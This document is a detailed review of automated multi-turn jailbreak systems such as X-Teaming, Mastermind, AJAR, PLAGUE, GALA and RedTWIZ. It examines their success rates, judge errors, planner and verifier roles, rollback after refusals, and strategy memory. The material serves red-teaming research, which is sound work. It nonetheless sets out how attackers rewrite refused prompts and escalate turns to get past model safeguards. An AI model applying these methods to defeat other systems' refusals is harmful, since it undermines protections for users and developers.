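
| Runs per goal | All goals at 0.2 | Half at 0.4, half at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 32% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% |
| 10 | 89% | 50% |
| 50 | Nearly 100% | 50% |

If an attacker achieves goal $g$ with probability $p_g$ in each run, ASR@k is the average of $1-(1-p_g)^k$ over all goals. For a given average single-run success rate, ASR@k is highest when every goal is equally hard, because extra runs help less with goals that are already easy and not at all with goals the attacker never achieves.

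Zhou and Arel's results for the two older attackers show how far real goals are from equal difficulty:

| Attacker and target | One run | Ten runs, if goals were equally hard | Ten runs, reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo, GPT-4 | 31.7% | 97.8% | 70.9% |
| Crescendo, Llama 3.1 70B | 28.0% | 96.3% | 77.0% |
| GOAT, GPT-4 | 46.6% | 99.8% | 87.9% |
| GOAT, Llama 3.1 70B | 55.0% | Over 99.9% | 91.0% |

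A single-run rate therefore can't be converted into a ten-run rate, or the reverse, without knowing how much the goals differ in difficulty. Assuming equal difficulty gives only a limit. The earlier estimate that GOAT needed a success rate of about 30% per conversation to reach 97% in ten conversations is a minimum, because uneven goals would require a higher average.

The shape of the ASR@k curve is more informative than any single point on it. If the curve is still climbing at ten runs, more runs of the same method will probably achieve more goals. If it has flattened, the remaining goals resist that method, and trying a different strategy is a better use of the budget than another ten runs. Two targets can have the same 20% single-run rate but differ over repeated runs. Attacks on one may eventually achieve every goal, while the other reliably protects half of them.

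### Errors in the score

A wider search also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly accepts 1% of failed replies, independently, the chance of at least one false success is 5% over five replies, 38% over 48 replies and 97% over 340. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since a judge that misreads one reply will probably misread similar ones, but the risk still grows with the number of replies.

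The search can also select for these errors. In *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (2025), a study of tree search on maths problems, the standard method expands the node the verifier scores highest. If the scores are noisy, the highest one is more likely than the others to be an overestimate. An attacker that keeps the highest-scoring conversations may therefore keep some that are less promising than their scores suggest.

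When Mehrotra and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5-Turbo as TAP's evaluator, its success rate against GPT-4-Turbo fell from 84% to 4%. The weaker model repeatedly misclassified failures as successes, so the searches stopped after about four calls. The problem was visible only because GPT-4 still judged the final results. GPT-3.5-Turbo would have counted many of these failures as successes.

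In TAP's main tests, GPT-4 was both evaluator and judge, so its errors could inflate the reported success rates. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore also labelled the replies by hand, without knowing which method had produced them. Under the human labels, TAP's average success rate across nine targets fell from 78% to 66% and PAIR's fell from 58% to 53%, which reduced TAP's lead from about 20 points to 13. The smaller lead is consistent with TAP's wider search having exploited more of GPT-4's errors, but the evidence is mixed because the human labels gave a higher rate than GPT-4 on a few targets.

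### Branches that are nearly the same

Extra branches help less if they all try the same thing. Yan and colleagues note that language models' biases tend to confine attacks to similar paths, and selection by score can make this worse. With TAP's settings, one prompt can have four descendants after one round and 16 after two, so the descendants of a prompt with a slightly inflated score could fill all ten places, leaving no room for other lines of attack.

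Tempest faces the same risk, since the conversations it keeps may share all but their last message. If the opening turn has made the cooking assistant more likely to refuse, that affects every branch that follows from it. Five such branches therefore improve the chance of success less than five independent runs would, just as ten runs help little on a goal the attacker never achieves. Sharing successful tactics between branches may make them even more alike.

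MUSE-A's exploration bonus doesn't solve this problem, because it counts how often the search has tried each move but ignores whether two moves mean the same thing. Two questions about the farm's tomatoes would count as separate options. A designer could limit how many survivors come from one parent, or compare messages by meaning and drop near-duplicates before sending them. Either rule would sometimes discard a good candidate, since a small change in wording can turn a refusal into an answer.

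## Dividing the work among planner, attacker, verifier and judge

An attacker has to plan, write messages, score replies and repair failures, and one model can do several of these jobs. GOAT uses a single model for all the reasoning during the conversation. X-Teaming divides the work among a planner, an attacker, a verifier and a prompt optimiser. Each role is a set of instructions with its own inputs, so two roles can share a model. X-Teaming's four roles run on two models.

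### Why designers split the attacker

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, argue that attackers that plan one turn at a time lose track of the goal, while those that follow a prewritten sequence can't recover from a refusal. In their system, Mastermind, a planner decides the steps of the attack and an executor writes each message. A controller then checks every reply and decides whether to continue, rewrite the message or abandon the plan.

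Splitting the work also lets designers choose a different model for each job. In X-Teaming, Rahman and colleagues used GPT-4o as the planner and verifier. They used Qwen-2.5-32B, a smaller open model, as the attacker and optimiser, partly because it costs less. The attacker runs far more often than the planner, so using a cheaper model for it saves more money. The verifier runs at every turn, but they still used the more expensive GPT-4o for it.

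### One turn of X-Teaming

The program that connects X-Teaming's roles is ordinary code. It compares scores, stores the history and calls the next role. Suppose the catering student has reached the second step of the plan, and the cooking assistant's previous reply scored 2. The turn could go like this:

| Role | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The plan and its current step, the conversation so far and its scores | Private reasoning, then a question about what sets the house sauce apart |
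| Cooking assistant (the target) | The conversation and the new question | A description of the taste that mentions one unusual ingredient |
| Verifier | The goal and the assistant's reply | A score of 3, with the reason that the reply reveals an ingredient but no recipe |
| Program | The new score and the previous one | An instruction to save the turn and move to the next step |

If the score had fallen to 1, the program would have sent the question, the score and the reason to the optimiser, which would have returned a new wording. The planner has no part in this turn, because the plan still has steps left.

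The verifier measures how close a reply comes to the final goal, so its score is a poor test of an early step. In one conversation that Rahman and colleagues reproduce, the target answered a harmless opening question at length, and the verifier gave the answer a 1, the same score as a refusal. In another, a similar opening answer scored 3.

Mastermind's planner avoids this problem by writing down the reply it expects at each step, which the controller compares with the actual reply. A general answer about families of sauces would score badly against the goal of getting the recipe, but the controller would accept it because the first step was meant to get that kind of answer.

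### X-Teaming's results

Rahman and colleagues tested X-Teaming on 159 HarmBench goals. The default configuration allowed ten plans per goal, seven turns per conversation and four rewriting attempts per step. For the two Claude models, they raised these limits to 50 plans, ten turns and five rewriting attempts.

| Target | Configuration | ASR | Average rewrites per successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
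| GPT-4o | Default | 94.3% | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Default | 98.1% | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Default | 87.4% | 0.22 |
| Llama-3-8B | Default | 85.5% | 1.40 |
| Llama-3-8B with extra safety training | Default | 91.8% | 0.71 |
| Llama-3-70B | Default | 84.9% | 1.20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Larger | 67.9% | 0.24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Larger | 96.2% | 0.43 |

Newer models have since superseded all the targets. The 96.2% result against Claude 3.7 Sonnet also came from the larger configuration, which allowed about seven times as many calls to the target.

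Even X-Teaming's default figures are success rates over ten attempts, because a goal counts as met if any of the ten plans works. GOAT, which uses a single attacker model, reached 94% against GPT-4o with ten five-turn conversations per goal. The two tests used different goals and judges, so they can't show that the systems are equally good, but X-Teaming's headline rate is no evidence that four roles work better than one.

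The comparison with ActorAttack has a similar weakness. Rahman and colleagues list ActorAttack at 84.5% against GPT-4o, the same figure Ren and colleagues had published. No whole number of goals out of 159 gives 84.5%, so the two attackers must have faced different sets of goals. ActorAttack's figures for Gemini 2.0 Flash (42.1%) and DeepSeek V3 (68.6%) are possible with 159 goals. Those comparisons are probably fairer, and X-Teaming leads by 45 and 30 points.

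X-Teaming did less well when Li, He and colleagues ran it as a baseline for their own system, Mastermind. On 200 HarmBench goals, it succeeded on 81% against GPT-4o, 79% against DeepSeek V3 and 52% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They report a limit of ten turns but not the number of plans, so a smaller search may explain much of the drop, especially for Claude. Researchers also have less reason to tune a baseline than their own system.

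### When the verifier is also the judge

X-Teaming used GPT-4o both as the verifier that steered the attack and as the judge for the reported results. A conversation stopped and counted as a success as soon as GPT-4o scored a reply 5. This arrangement is common, and Li and colleagues' 2026 survey uses it in defining a multi-turn jailbreak, with the same judge's score guiding the attacker and determining success.

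The arrangement inflates success rates because a false success ends the attack, while a false failure can often be corrected later. Suppose the cooking assistant invents a recipe and presents it as the house recipe. The verifier can't check it against the real one, so it may give a 5, and the attack is recorded as a success. If the verifier instead underrates a reply that contains the real recipe, the conversation continues and the attacker can still get a 5.

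The optimiser adds to the problem because its task is to raise the verifier's score, and it receives both the scoring scale and the verifier's reason for the last score. One rewrite may get more of the recipe out of the assistant, while another may get a longer, more confident reply with invented quantities. X-Teaming treats the two as equally good if both score 5.

When GPT-4o was the target, it also wrote the plans and graded its own replies. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that using a language model as a verifier may bias the results, and they compared GPT-4o's verdicts with those of two other classifiers. HarmBench's classifier agreed with GPT-4o 84.5% of the time, and Llama Guard 3 did so 69.1% of the time. They consider the 84.5% agreement strong support for using GPT-4o.

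That figure is less reassuring than it looks, because GPT-4o marked about 88% of goals as met across the eight targets. If the comparison used one verdict per goal, a classifier that labelled everything a success would have agreed with GPT-4o about 88% of the time, more often than HarmBench's classifier did. The overall agreement also doesn't show which model was more lenient. At worst, if every disagreement were over a goal that only GPT-4o marked as met, the average success rate would be about 73% under HarmBench's classifier and 57% under Llama Guard 3.

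Llama Guard 3 is the less informative check because it classifies text as safe or unsafe and doesn't test whether a reply meets a particular goal. In a later comparison, Zhang and colleagues' version of X-Teaming succeeded on 87.9% of goals against GPT-4o according to its own judge, and on 72.6% when three judges had to agree.

### Checking the judge

Rahman and colleagues also note that HarmBench's classifier agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time in its developers' tests. Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, argue that such tests are too easy, because attacks produce stranger replies than those developers use to validate their judges. They collected 6,642 human labels for replies from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a balanced sample, four well-known judges, including HarmBench's classifier, did only slightly better than chance on average.

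Judges may still be useful on ordinary replies. Schwinn and colleagues labelled only replies that another automatic judge had marked as harmful, which removed nearly all the plain refusals and left the difficult cases. They also didn't test any multi-turn attacks. But an attacker that stops at its first high score produces the same kind of sample, since every reply it reports has already passed its own judge.

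Adding another automatic judge at the end helps only partly, because the two judges may share a blind spot that the search may have found. The attack in *REPRO* (2026) scored 100% under its own judge and again when rescored with other rubrics, but *REPRO* still calls the figures judge-specific. Its later checks found no false positives, but it notes that such checks can't limit how many false positives a search produces when the judge being checked also guided that search.

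Human labels can provide a correction. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) uses people to estimate the judge's precision $\hat p$, the share of its positive verdicts that are correct. If the judge accepts $K_z$ replies for goal $z$, and there are $B$ goals, the corrected success rate is

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{z=1}^{B}\left[1-(1-\hat p)^{K_z}\right]$$

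The bracket is the chance that at least one of the accepted replies is genuine, if the judge's errors are independent. With a precision of 0.5, one accepted reply counts as 0.5 of a success and three count as 0.875. An attacker that stops after one accepted reply per goal gets the largest correction, because its success rate is multiplied by $\hat p$. At a precision of 0.9, a reported success rate of 94.3% would become 85%.

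The correction lowered that paper's success rates, particularly against a model with circuit breakers, but its trained attacker still clearly outperformed the untrained method it started from. Optimising against a flawed judge can therefore produce a better attacker, even if the reported rates are too high.

A target's developer could also exploit the verifier's errors. *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (2026) studies targets that mislead an attacker's judge into false positives, as the cooking assistant would by inventing a recipe. It tests attackers that combine six judges and count a reply as a success only if enough of them agree. These attackers were harder to mislead but missed more real successes. To prevent a false success from ending the attack early, the extra judges would have to run in every cycle, which would take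 much more computation.

### AJAR's orchestrating agent

In X-Teaming, fixed code decides which role acts next. *AJAR* (Dou and Yang, 2026) gives that decision to another language model, the auditor. AJAR offers Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming as sets of services, which the auditor calls through MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect language models to outside tools). X-Teaming's services write a plan, write a question, improve a question, revise the plan and score a reply. Crescendo needs only three services, which set up the attack, write the next question and score the reply.

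The services propose and score messages, while the auditor controls what the target sees. The auditor can keep a turn, start a branch or roll the conversation back. Rollback works like Crescendo's backtracking, but AJAR makes it available to every attack. If the cooking assistant refuses to give the catering student quantities, the auditor can remove that exchange, get a better question from X-Teaming's optimiser service and continue from the previous answer.

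Dou and Yang argue that the original X-Teaming needs this operation. X-Teaming keeps the best attempt at each step in its own records, but they say the target has already seen the failed ones.

The AJAR experiments used DeepSeek V3.2 as the auditor and one small target, Llama-3.1-8B, on 200 HarmBench goals. Each conversation had at most seven turns, with up to three retries per turn. A score of 4 or 5 counted as success, whereas Rahman and colleagues required a 5.

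| Set-up | X-Teaming | Crescendo | ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing implementation | 65.0% | 87.5% (in PyRIT) | 46.5% |
| AJAR | 76.0% | 91.0% | 51.0% |
| AJAR, with tools for the target | 55.5% | 78.0% | 56.0% |

X-Teaming's rise from 65.0% to 76.0% is a net gain of 22 goals. AJAR met 47 goals that the original missed and missed 25 that the original met. Dou and Yang report a p-value below 0.001, but a standard paired test on these counts gives about 0.01. The gain is still probably real, but the evidence is weaker than they claim. Crescendo's smaller gain, with 22 goals gained and 15 lost, could easily be chance.

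It's harder to tell how much of X-Teaming's gain came from rollback. AJAR rolled back at least once in 36 of the 47 conversations that it alone won, and Dou and Yang take this as evidence that control over the history produced the gain. But difficult goals lead to more refusals, and so to more rollbacks, whether or not rollback helps. AJAR also replaced X-Teaming's fixed code with a capable language model. Testing AJAR with rollback switched off would separate these effects, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

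When the target could only chat, all three attacks had higher overall success rates under AJAR than in their original versions, although the original X-Teaming did better on misinformation goals. When Dou and Yang gave the target simulated tools to call, Crescendo's rate fell by 13 points and X-Teaming's by 20.5, both too much to be chance. ActorAttack's rate rose by five points, which could be chance. Dou and Yang suggest that tool calls interrupt the gradual build-up on which Crescendo and X-Teaming depend. A success rate from a plain chat test may therefore be a poor predictor of how the same model behaves as an agent with tools.

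### What each role adds

Rahman and colleagues switched off only one of X-Teaming's roles, the optimiser, and found that allowing it even one rewrite clearly helped. In the main tests, though, successful attacks on GPT-4o used 0.38 rewrites on average, so at least 62% of them didn't use the optimiser. The researchers don't report a version without the planner, or one in which a single model with a single set of instructions does everything.

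Li, He and colleagues came closest to running such a test. They added Mastermind's roles one at a time, using GPT-5 as the target and 50 HarmBench goals.

| Roles | ASR | Goals met, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Executor alone | 30% | 15 |
| Executor and planner | 46% | 23 |
| Executor, planner and controller | 56% | 28 |

With only 50 goals, the gain from adding either the planner or the controller could be chance, but the combined gain of 13 goals probably isn't, so the two together seem to help. The experiment doesn't show that they need to be separate models, because each also added instructions and model calls, and the controller added retries. A fairer test would give the executor the same number of calls and tell it to plan and check its own work.

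Mastermind's success depended heavily on the quality of its planner. The full system, which also draws on a store of lessons from earlier attacks, succeeded on about 65% of goals against GPT-5 with DeepSeek V3 as the planner but only about 30% with Llama 3.3 70B. The result with Llama was no better than the executor achieved alone, so a separate planner seems to help only if it plans well.

*JPRO* (2025) attacks models that accept both images and text. It uses a planner, an attacker, a verifier and a modifier that corrects messages when they stray from the plan. Without the modifier, the attacks drifted off topic and succeeded less often against GPT-4o. This supports having a check on drift, but it doesn't test whether the attacker could do the checking itself.

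### Costs and failures

Each extra role adds calls to a language model. An ordinary turn of X-Teaming takes three calls, one each to the attacker, the target and the verifier. GOAT takes two because it has no verifier. Not counting the planner's calls, if no plan works, X-Teaming makes at least 210 calls per goal in its default configuration and at least 1,500 in its larger one.

Most successes take far fewer calls to the target model. If every failed plan used all its turns, Rahman and colleagues' averages imply that each success took about 9 calls to GPT-4o, 40 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 103 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

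More roles also mean more models that might refuse. Pavlova and colleagues avoided this in GOAT by using a helpful-only attacker, but X-Teaming uses ordinary safety-trained models for all four roles. A planner's refusal is obvious because it leaves no plan, but if the program doesn't notice an attacker's refusal, it could send the refusal to the cooking assistant as the next message. The assistant's reply would get a low score, making the assistant look more resistant than it is.

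Schwinn and colleagues left proprietary models out of their study partly because providers often suspended accounts that sent harmful queries for judgement.

One role's output can also contradict another role's instructions. X-Teaming's standing instructions tell the attacker to hint at the goal in its last message and never ask for it directly, even if the plan calls for a direct request. In one successful attack that Rahman and colleagues reproduce, the planner ended the plan with a direct request and the attacker followed it, so the attack's success is little evidence of whether the indirect wording the instructions require helps.

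A scoring error can spread through several roles. Suppose the verifier overlooks the ingredient in the cooking assistant's answer and lowers the score. The optimiser is then wrongly told that the question failed and rewrites it, and the attacker builds on the result. *ATTCK-R* (2026) notes that a judging mistake mid-conversation changes the later turns, because its attacker plans each turn using the judge's verdicts. Rescoring the saved replies with a better judge corrects the verdicts, but it can't recover the conversation the attacker would have had with accurate scores.

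## Carrying lessons from one conversation to the next

R³ keeps notes on its failures but uses them only within a single run. If it has learned that the cooking assistant describes flavours freely, it has to discover this again when its next goal is the marinade recipe. Other attackers store what they learn, as text or as counts of successes, and use it for later goals without changing the attacker model's weights.

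### What an agent can keep

After a successful run for the sauce recipe, an agent could keep three kinds of record:

| Record | Example | When it could help |
|---|---|---|
| A successful plan | The catering student's questions, in order | For a similar goal, such as the marinade recipe |
| A failed tactic | Rewording a request for quantities did not work after two refusals | In a similar situation, whatever the goal |
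| A profile of the target | This assistant answers questions about flavour but not about quantities | For any goal, but only with this assistant |

*RedCodeAgent* (2025), which tests coding agents, stores the whole interaction, its result and the attacker's reflection on it. For a new task, it retrieves similar successful records as demonstrations. *ASPIRE* (2026), which also tests agents, stores shorter lessons. Each records whether a strategy was productive, when the lesson applies, what happened and what to do next. ASPIRE keeps these lessons separate from its map of the current target's behaviour because advice about when to abandon a failing approach may apply to other targets, while the map does not.

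Retrieval also has to be selective, because a long list of strategies takes up space in the attacker's input. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) describes an attacker for prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that an agent will read. The attacker uses a router to select the relevant strategies, which shortened its input without lowering the success rate.

### PLAGUE's library of plans

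*PLAGUE* (2025) splits each run into three phases:

1. In the planner phase, the attacker model writes a short series of questions that ends with the goal. The program drops the last question.
2. In the primer phase, the attacker asks the remaining questions, adapting them to the target's replies. A scorer rates each reply out of 10 against the question just asked, so a good answer to a harmless question scores well. If the score is below 7, the program removes the turn from the target's history and gives the attacker the scorer's criticism.
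3. In the finisher phase, an existing attack such as GOAT or Crescendo continues the conversation and works directly towards the goal. A score above 8 ends the run as a success.

PLAGUE worked best with two-question plans. The program drops the second question, so the primer needs just one successful turn and the finisher can use up to five of the six calls to the target.

After a success, PLAGUE stores the strategy's name, its definition and the exact questions that worked, indexed by a vector for the goal. For a new goal, it retrieves at most two entries whose goals have a cosine similarity of at least 0.6. If it finds fewer than two, it adds a random entry. The library starts with two strategies adapted from Crescendo's examples, so the planner always has an example to work from.

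This library stores only successful attempts. Failed attempts, with their scores and criticism, stay in the attacker's history for the current run, and the attacker can't use them for the next goal.

PLAGUE's developers tested it on 200 HarmBench goals. They allowed six calls per attempt, counting refused turns, took the better of two attempts and averaged the results over three runs. The headline success rates are 81.4% against OpenAI's o3 and 67.3% against Claude Opus 4.1, both 2025 models that newer ones have replaced. But these figures are averages of a graded score, not shares of goals met. For each reply, the score is

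$$S = (1-r)\,\frac{c+s-2}{8}$$

where $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and $c$ and $s$ rate how convincing and how specific the reply is, from 1 to 5. If every reply scored 4 on both scales, the "success rate" would be 75%. By the developers' stricter yes-or-no measure, PLAGUE met 66.2% of goals against o3 and 46.7% against Claude Opus 4.1. The best earlier attacks met 44.5% and 35.2%.

The developers also added PLAGUE's parts to GOAT one at a time. These are the yes-or-no results:

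| Configuration | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GOAT | 44.5% | 14.2% |
| With backtracking | 47.0% | 24.8% |
| With the scorer's criticism as well | 59.0% | 25.7% |
| With a planner as well | 58.2% | 31.0% |
| With retrieved plans as well | 66.2% | 31.8% |

Retrieval added eight points against o3, which is unlikely to be chance with three runs of 200 goals. It added less than one point, or fewer than two goals, against Claude Opus 4.1. *PLAGUE* ranks retrieval as the second most important part against Claude, but this is true only on the graded score. On the yes-or-no measure, the planner added more than five points and retrieval added the least.

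Without retrieval, the planner has no worked examples, so the gain on o3 could come from seeing any good plan, including the two supplied at the start, rather than from seeing plans for similar past goals. Giving the planner two random plans every time would test this. PLAGUE raises a similar doubt about AutoDAN-Turbo, an earlier single-turn attacker with a strategy library, reporting that only the library's human-written strategies made a discernible difference.

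### GALA's two levels of learning

*Strategize Globally, Adapt Locally* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced GALA (Global and Local Learning Agent), which keeps different lessons for different lengths of time. It starts with six tactics from the 2024 study of human red-teamers. When it classifies a conversation as successful, it looks for new tactics in the transcript and updates a guide that matches types of goal to tactics. The new tactics and the guide carry over to later goals.

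When a conversation fails, GALA writes suggestions for better wording, using the same kind of written criticism as X-Teaming's optimiser, and uses them only when it retries the same goal. Chen and colleagues argue that wording is too specific to carry over to other goals and that keeping it for longer might do harm. In the sauce example, GALA might store for all later goals the lesson that a professional persona suits requests for recipes, but use the advice to avoid the word "quantities" only in its next attempt at the sauce.

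Chen and colleagues tested GALA on JailbreakBench's 100 goals, with five turns per conversation and one retry if the agent classified its first attempt as a failure. GALA achieved 91% of the goals against GPT-3.5-Turbo, 87% against Llama 3.1 8B and 92% against Llama 3.1 70B. GOAT, with the same six tactics and a retry, achieved six or seven fewer goals against each target.

They then switched off each level of learning against Llama 3.1 8B:

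| Learning | ASR | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0.22 |
| Tactics only | 83% | 0.24 |
| Wording only | 83% | 0.23 |
| Both | 87% | 0.24 |
| Both, with unlimited retries | 91% | 0.23 |

Without learning, GALA did exactly as well as GOAT on this target. Each level of learning added three goals on its own, and the two together added seven. If learning made no difference, two samples of 100 would still differ by seven or more roughly one time in five. The results are consistent with a small benefit, but a gain of three goals is far too small to establish that lessons about tactics carry over.

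The last row also shows that GALA sometimes learns from failed attacks. With unlimited retries, it continued until it had classified every goal as met, but the final judge accepted only 91. GALA looks for new tactics after every conversation it classifies as a success, so about nine of its lessons came from attacks that the judge rejected. PLAGUE runs a similar risk because its own scorer decides which plans to store.

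### RedTWIZ's record of each target

RedTWIZ's scheduler keeps only a count of how often each attack strategy has succeeded against a given target, and no plans or lessons. Horal and colleagues built RedTWIZ for the 2025 Amazon Nova AI Challenge, in which university teams attacked coding assistants that other teams had defended. Horal's team had seven strategies and a limited number of conversations with each defender. They could first try the strategies in a probing stage that didn't count towards the result.

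The upper level of the planner chooses a strategy for the whole conversation, and the lower level chooses one of ten categories of harmful code. Horal and colleagues used the UCB rule described earlier for the upper level. The rule suits this choice better than it suits AMT-X's choice of tactics, because 200 conversations allow many tries of each of the seven strategies.

They compared it with three other rules. Round-robin takes the strategies in turn regardless of their results, so it serves as a baseline without memory. Epsilon-greedy picks the strategy with the best record but chooses at random 30% of the time. Thompson sampling uses the probability distribution $\text{Beta}(1+a,\,1+b)$ to represent uncertainty about the success rate of a strategy with $a$ successes and $b$ failures. It draws one number from each strategy's distribution and picks the strategy with the highest number.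 Each rule ran for 200 conversations after 200 probing conversations.

| Rule | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Amazon Nova Pro | Most-used strategy against Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | 78% | 29% | 80% | 29 conversations |
| Epsilon-greedy | 85% | 57% | 85% | 147 |
| UCB | 84% | 65.5% | 87.5% | 57 |
| Thompson sampling | 84% | 70.5% | 87% | 121 |

A scheduler's possible gain is limited by how much its strategies' success rates differ. If strategy $i$ succeeds at rate $\mu_i$ and gets a share $w_i$ of the conversations, the expected success rate is $\sum_i w_i \mu_i$, which can't exceed the best strategy's rate. Against Llama, six of the seven strategies succeeded at least 79% of the time under round-robin, so identifying the best one could help only a little. Success rates differed much more against Claude.

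The 36.5-point gain from UCB against Claude is probably overstated, though. Horal and colleagues also tested each strategy separately, and the success rates average about 44% for Claude. Round-robin uses the strategies equally, so it should have come close to 44%, but it reached only 29%. The same calculation gives about 78% for Llama and 77% for Nova Pro, close to their measured round-robin rates. The Claude baseline therefore looks unusually low. Measured from 44%, the gain would be about 21 points, which is still the clearest benefit of memory in these three systems.

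The lower level of the planner made no clear difference. Against Llama, success rates under the four rules for choosing a category ranged from 84% to 87.5%, a spread that could easily be chance. With ten categories to try for each strategy, 200 conversations gave little evidence about any one pairing of strategy and category.

### Goals that are already in memory

PLAGUE and GALA both collect lessons from the same benchmark goals they are tested on. Each goal is new when the attacker first reaches it, but the library may already contain a plan for a nearly identical one. HarmBench includes goals that ask for the same kind of text on different subjects, and *PLAGUE* uses such a pair to illustrate retrieval. PLAGUE's eight-point gain against o3 amounts to 16 goals out of 200, so it would be enough for 16 goals to have a similar goal earlier in the list.

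*PLAGUE* explains that the planner improves because it receives "the exact steps that worked for an identical question". If the library carries over between the three runs, later runs can retrieve a plan that has already worked on the goal being tested.

By the time GALA reaches the last of the ten goals in a JailbreakBench category, it may have refined its guide on the other nine. This helps a developer who wants to find every failure on a fixed list, but success on the later goals is weaker evidence that the lessons would help with a request nobody anticipated.

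Li, He and colleagues reduce this overlap in Mastermind. They run attacks on a sandbox model with goals different from the test goals, and a separate model extracts general strategies from the successful attacks, leaving out the content of the original request. A stricter test would also remove test goals that closely resemble the stored ones, freeze the strategy library and compare its results with those from an empty library.

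An attacker that practises separately makes calls that don't count towards its budget in the test. RedTWIZ uses 200 probing conversations per target to build its record, so an attacker without memory should be allowed the same number to improve its strategies.

### When the target changes

Horal and colleagues' tournament results show how quickly an attack can become less effective. RedTWIZ scored 34.93% in the second tournament and 12.29% in the third, although the team had refined its strategies and added the lower level of the planner. The team attributes the drop to stronger defences. The defenders had also become strict enough to refuse some harmless requests, so part of the drop may have come from their refusing almost anything that looked suspicious.

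A long record can make an attacker slow to notice such a change. Suppose one strategy has succeeded in 90 of 150 conversations and another steadily succeeds 30% of the time. The target's developer then releases an update that cuts the first strategy's success rate to 10%. Leaving aside UCB's exploration bonus, the first strategy's average would take another 225 conversations to fall to 30%, more than the 200 that RedTWIZ had with each defender in the second tournament. Probing the target shortly before the test reduces this risk, and giving recent results more weight would too.

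Lessons from one target may not apply to another either. RedTreez, one of RedTWIZ's seven strategies, stores a tree of tactics with the success rate of each branch. Horal and colleagues built the tree against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a 66% success rate, then reused it against three other general-purpose models, with success rates of 74% to 91%. They conclude that the stored tactics transfer well. But they don't compare these rates with the same attacker's results without the tree, and most of their other strategies also did better against Llama and Nova Pro than against Claude.

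RedTreez did badly against the specially defended coding assistants. In the second tournament, RedTWIZ's planner used it in only eight of 1,000 conversations, two of which succeeded. Horal and colleagues suggest that RedTreez's role-play was too unlike the ordinary coding requests that the defenders had trained their models on.

### Whether memory narrows the attacks

An attacker that remembers only its successes tends to repeat them. If the agent obtains the sauce recipe by posing as a catering student, it may use the same persona for the marinade and the dessert, and never discover that the assistant also reveals recipes to a customer with an allergy. The success rate would be high, but the developer would learn about only one weakness.

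Scheduling rules with similar success rates can differ in how widely they try attack strategies. In RedTWIZ, epsilon-greedy succeeded against Llama 85% of the time and UCB 84%, but epsilon-greedy used one strategy in almost three-quarters of its conversations. Thompson sampling never used two of the seven strategies. Horal and colleagues chose UCB partly because it kept trying strategies besides the one it used most.

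The evidence from PLAGUE is less direct. Replacing its planner with ActorAttack's and removing the strategy library made its attacks about 15% more varied, but because both changed at once, the library may not have been what limited variety. PLAGUE describes the loss in success as negligible, but against Claude Opus 4.1, with Crescendo as the finisher, ActorAttack's planner met 39.1% of goals and PLAGUE's own met 46.7%.

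GALA's diversity scores barely changed when Chen and colleagues switched learning on. They credit learning for GALA's lead over GOAT, which scored 0.19 on the same target, but GALA already scored 0.22 without learning. The score measures only how much successful attacks on the same goal differ across three parallel trials. An attacker that learned to use one tactic for every goal could keep the same score as long as its wording varied between trials. To detect that narrowing, a tester would have to compare the tactics used across different goals, early and late in the sequence.

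## How much planning adds over a fixed escalation script

Planning could help an attacker in three ways. It could order the turns so that the conversation escalates instead of repeating one request. It could let the attacker adapt each message to the target's replies. It could also supply many routes to the goal instead of one. Evidence for one of these benefits isn't evidence for the others.

"Fixed escalation script" can also mean either a prewritten list of questions that the attacker sends whatever the target replies, or a fixed strategy that the attacker follows while writing each message in response to the last reply. Crescendo is the second kind, and it uses the same strategy for every goal. If Crescendo does as well as X-Teaming, that is evidence against the value of generating plans, but not against the value of adapting to replies.

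### Escalation against repetition

In their 2026 survey, Li and colleagues compared three ways of pursuing the 100 JailbreakBench goals, with DeepSeek-V3 as the attacker. The direct attack made the request once. The persistent attack rephrased the request after each refusal, up to ten times. The staged attack used Foot-in-the-Door (FITD), an existing method that moves from safe, related topics to increasingly sensitive ones over at most ten turns.

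With the cooking assistant, the persistent attacker would ask for the sauce recipe in up to ten wordings, while the staged attacker would start by asking about sauces in general and ask for the recipe last.

| Target | Direct | Persistent | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Rephrasing raised success by only two to six points. The staged attack beat the persistent one by 35 to 59 points, far more than chance would produce with 100 goals.

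Persistent rephrasing is a weak form of repetition, though, because the attacker repeats itself within one conversation, where the target's earlier refusals probably make another refusal more likely. Ten fresh conversations would be a stronger baseline, given how quickly repeated runs can raise a success rate. Unlike a simple escalating script, FITD can also respond to a refusal by adding an intermediate turn or pushing the target to answer more fully.

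The judge may have widened the gap too. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge, with JailbreakBench's evaluation prompt, and counted 4 or 5 out of 5 as a success. FITD's results are unusually sensitive to the choice of judge. When Zhang and colleagues ran FITD against GPT-4o as the target, it succeeded on 86.8% of HarmBench goals according to its developers' judge, but on only 17.6% when three judges had to agree. If the 71% in the table fell in the same proportion, it would be about 14%, close to the direct attack's 12%.

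That is a worst case, but a lenient judge would favour the staged attack. A well-defended model mostly refuses direct requests, and almost any judge would score a flat refusal as a failure. A staged conversation is more likely to produce replies that touch on the goal without meeting it, which a lenient judge may score as successes. Li and colleagues used the same judge throughout, so the size of the gap under a stricter judge is unknown.

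### The order and pace of the turns

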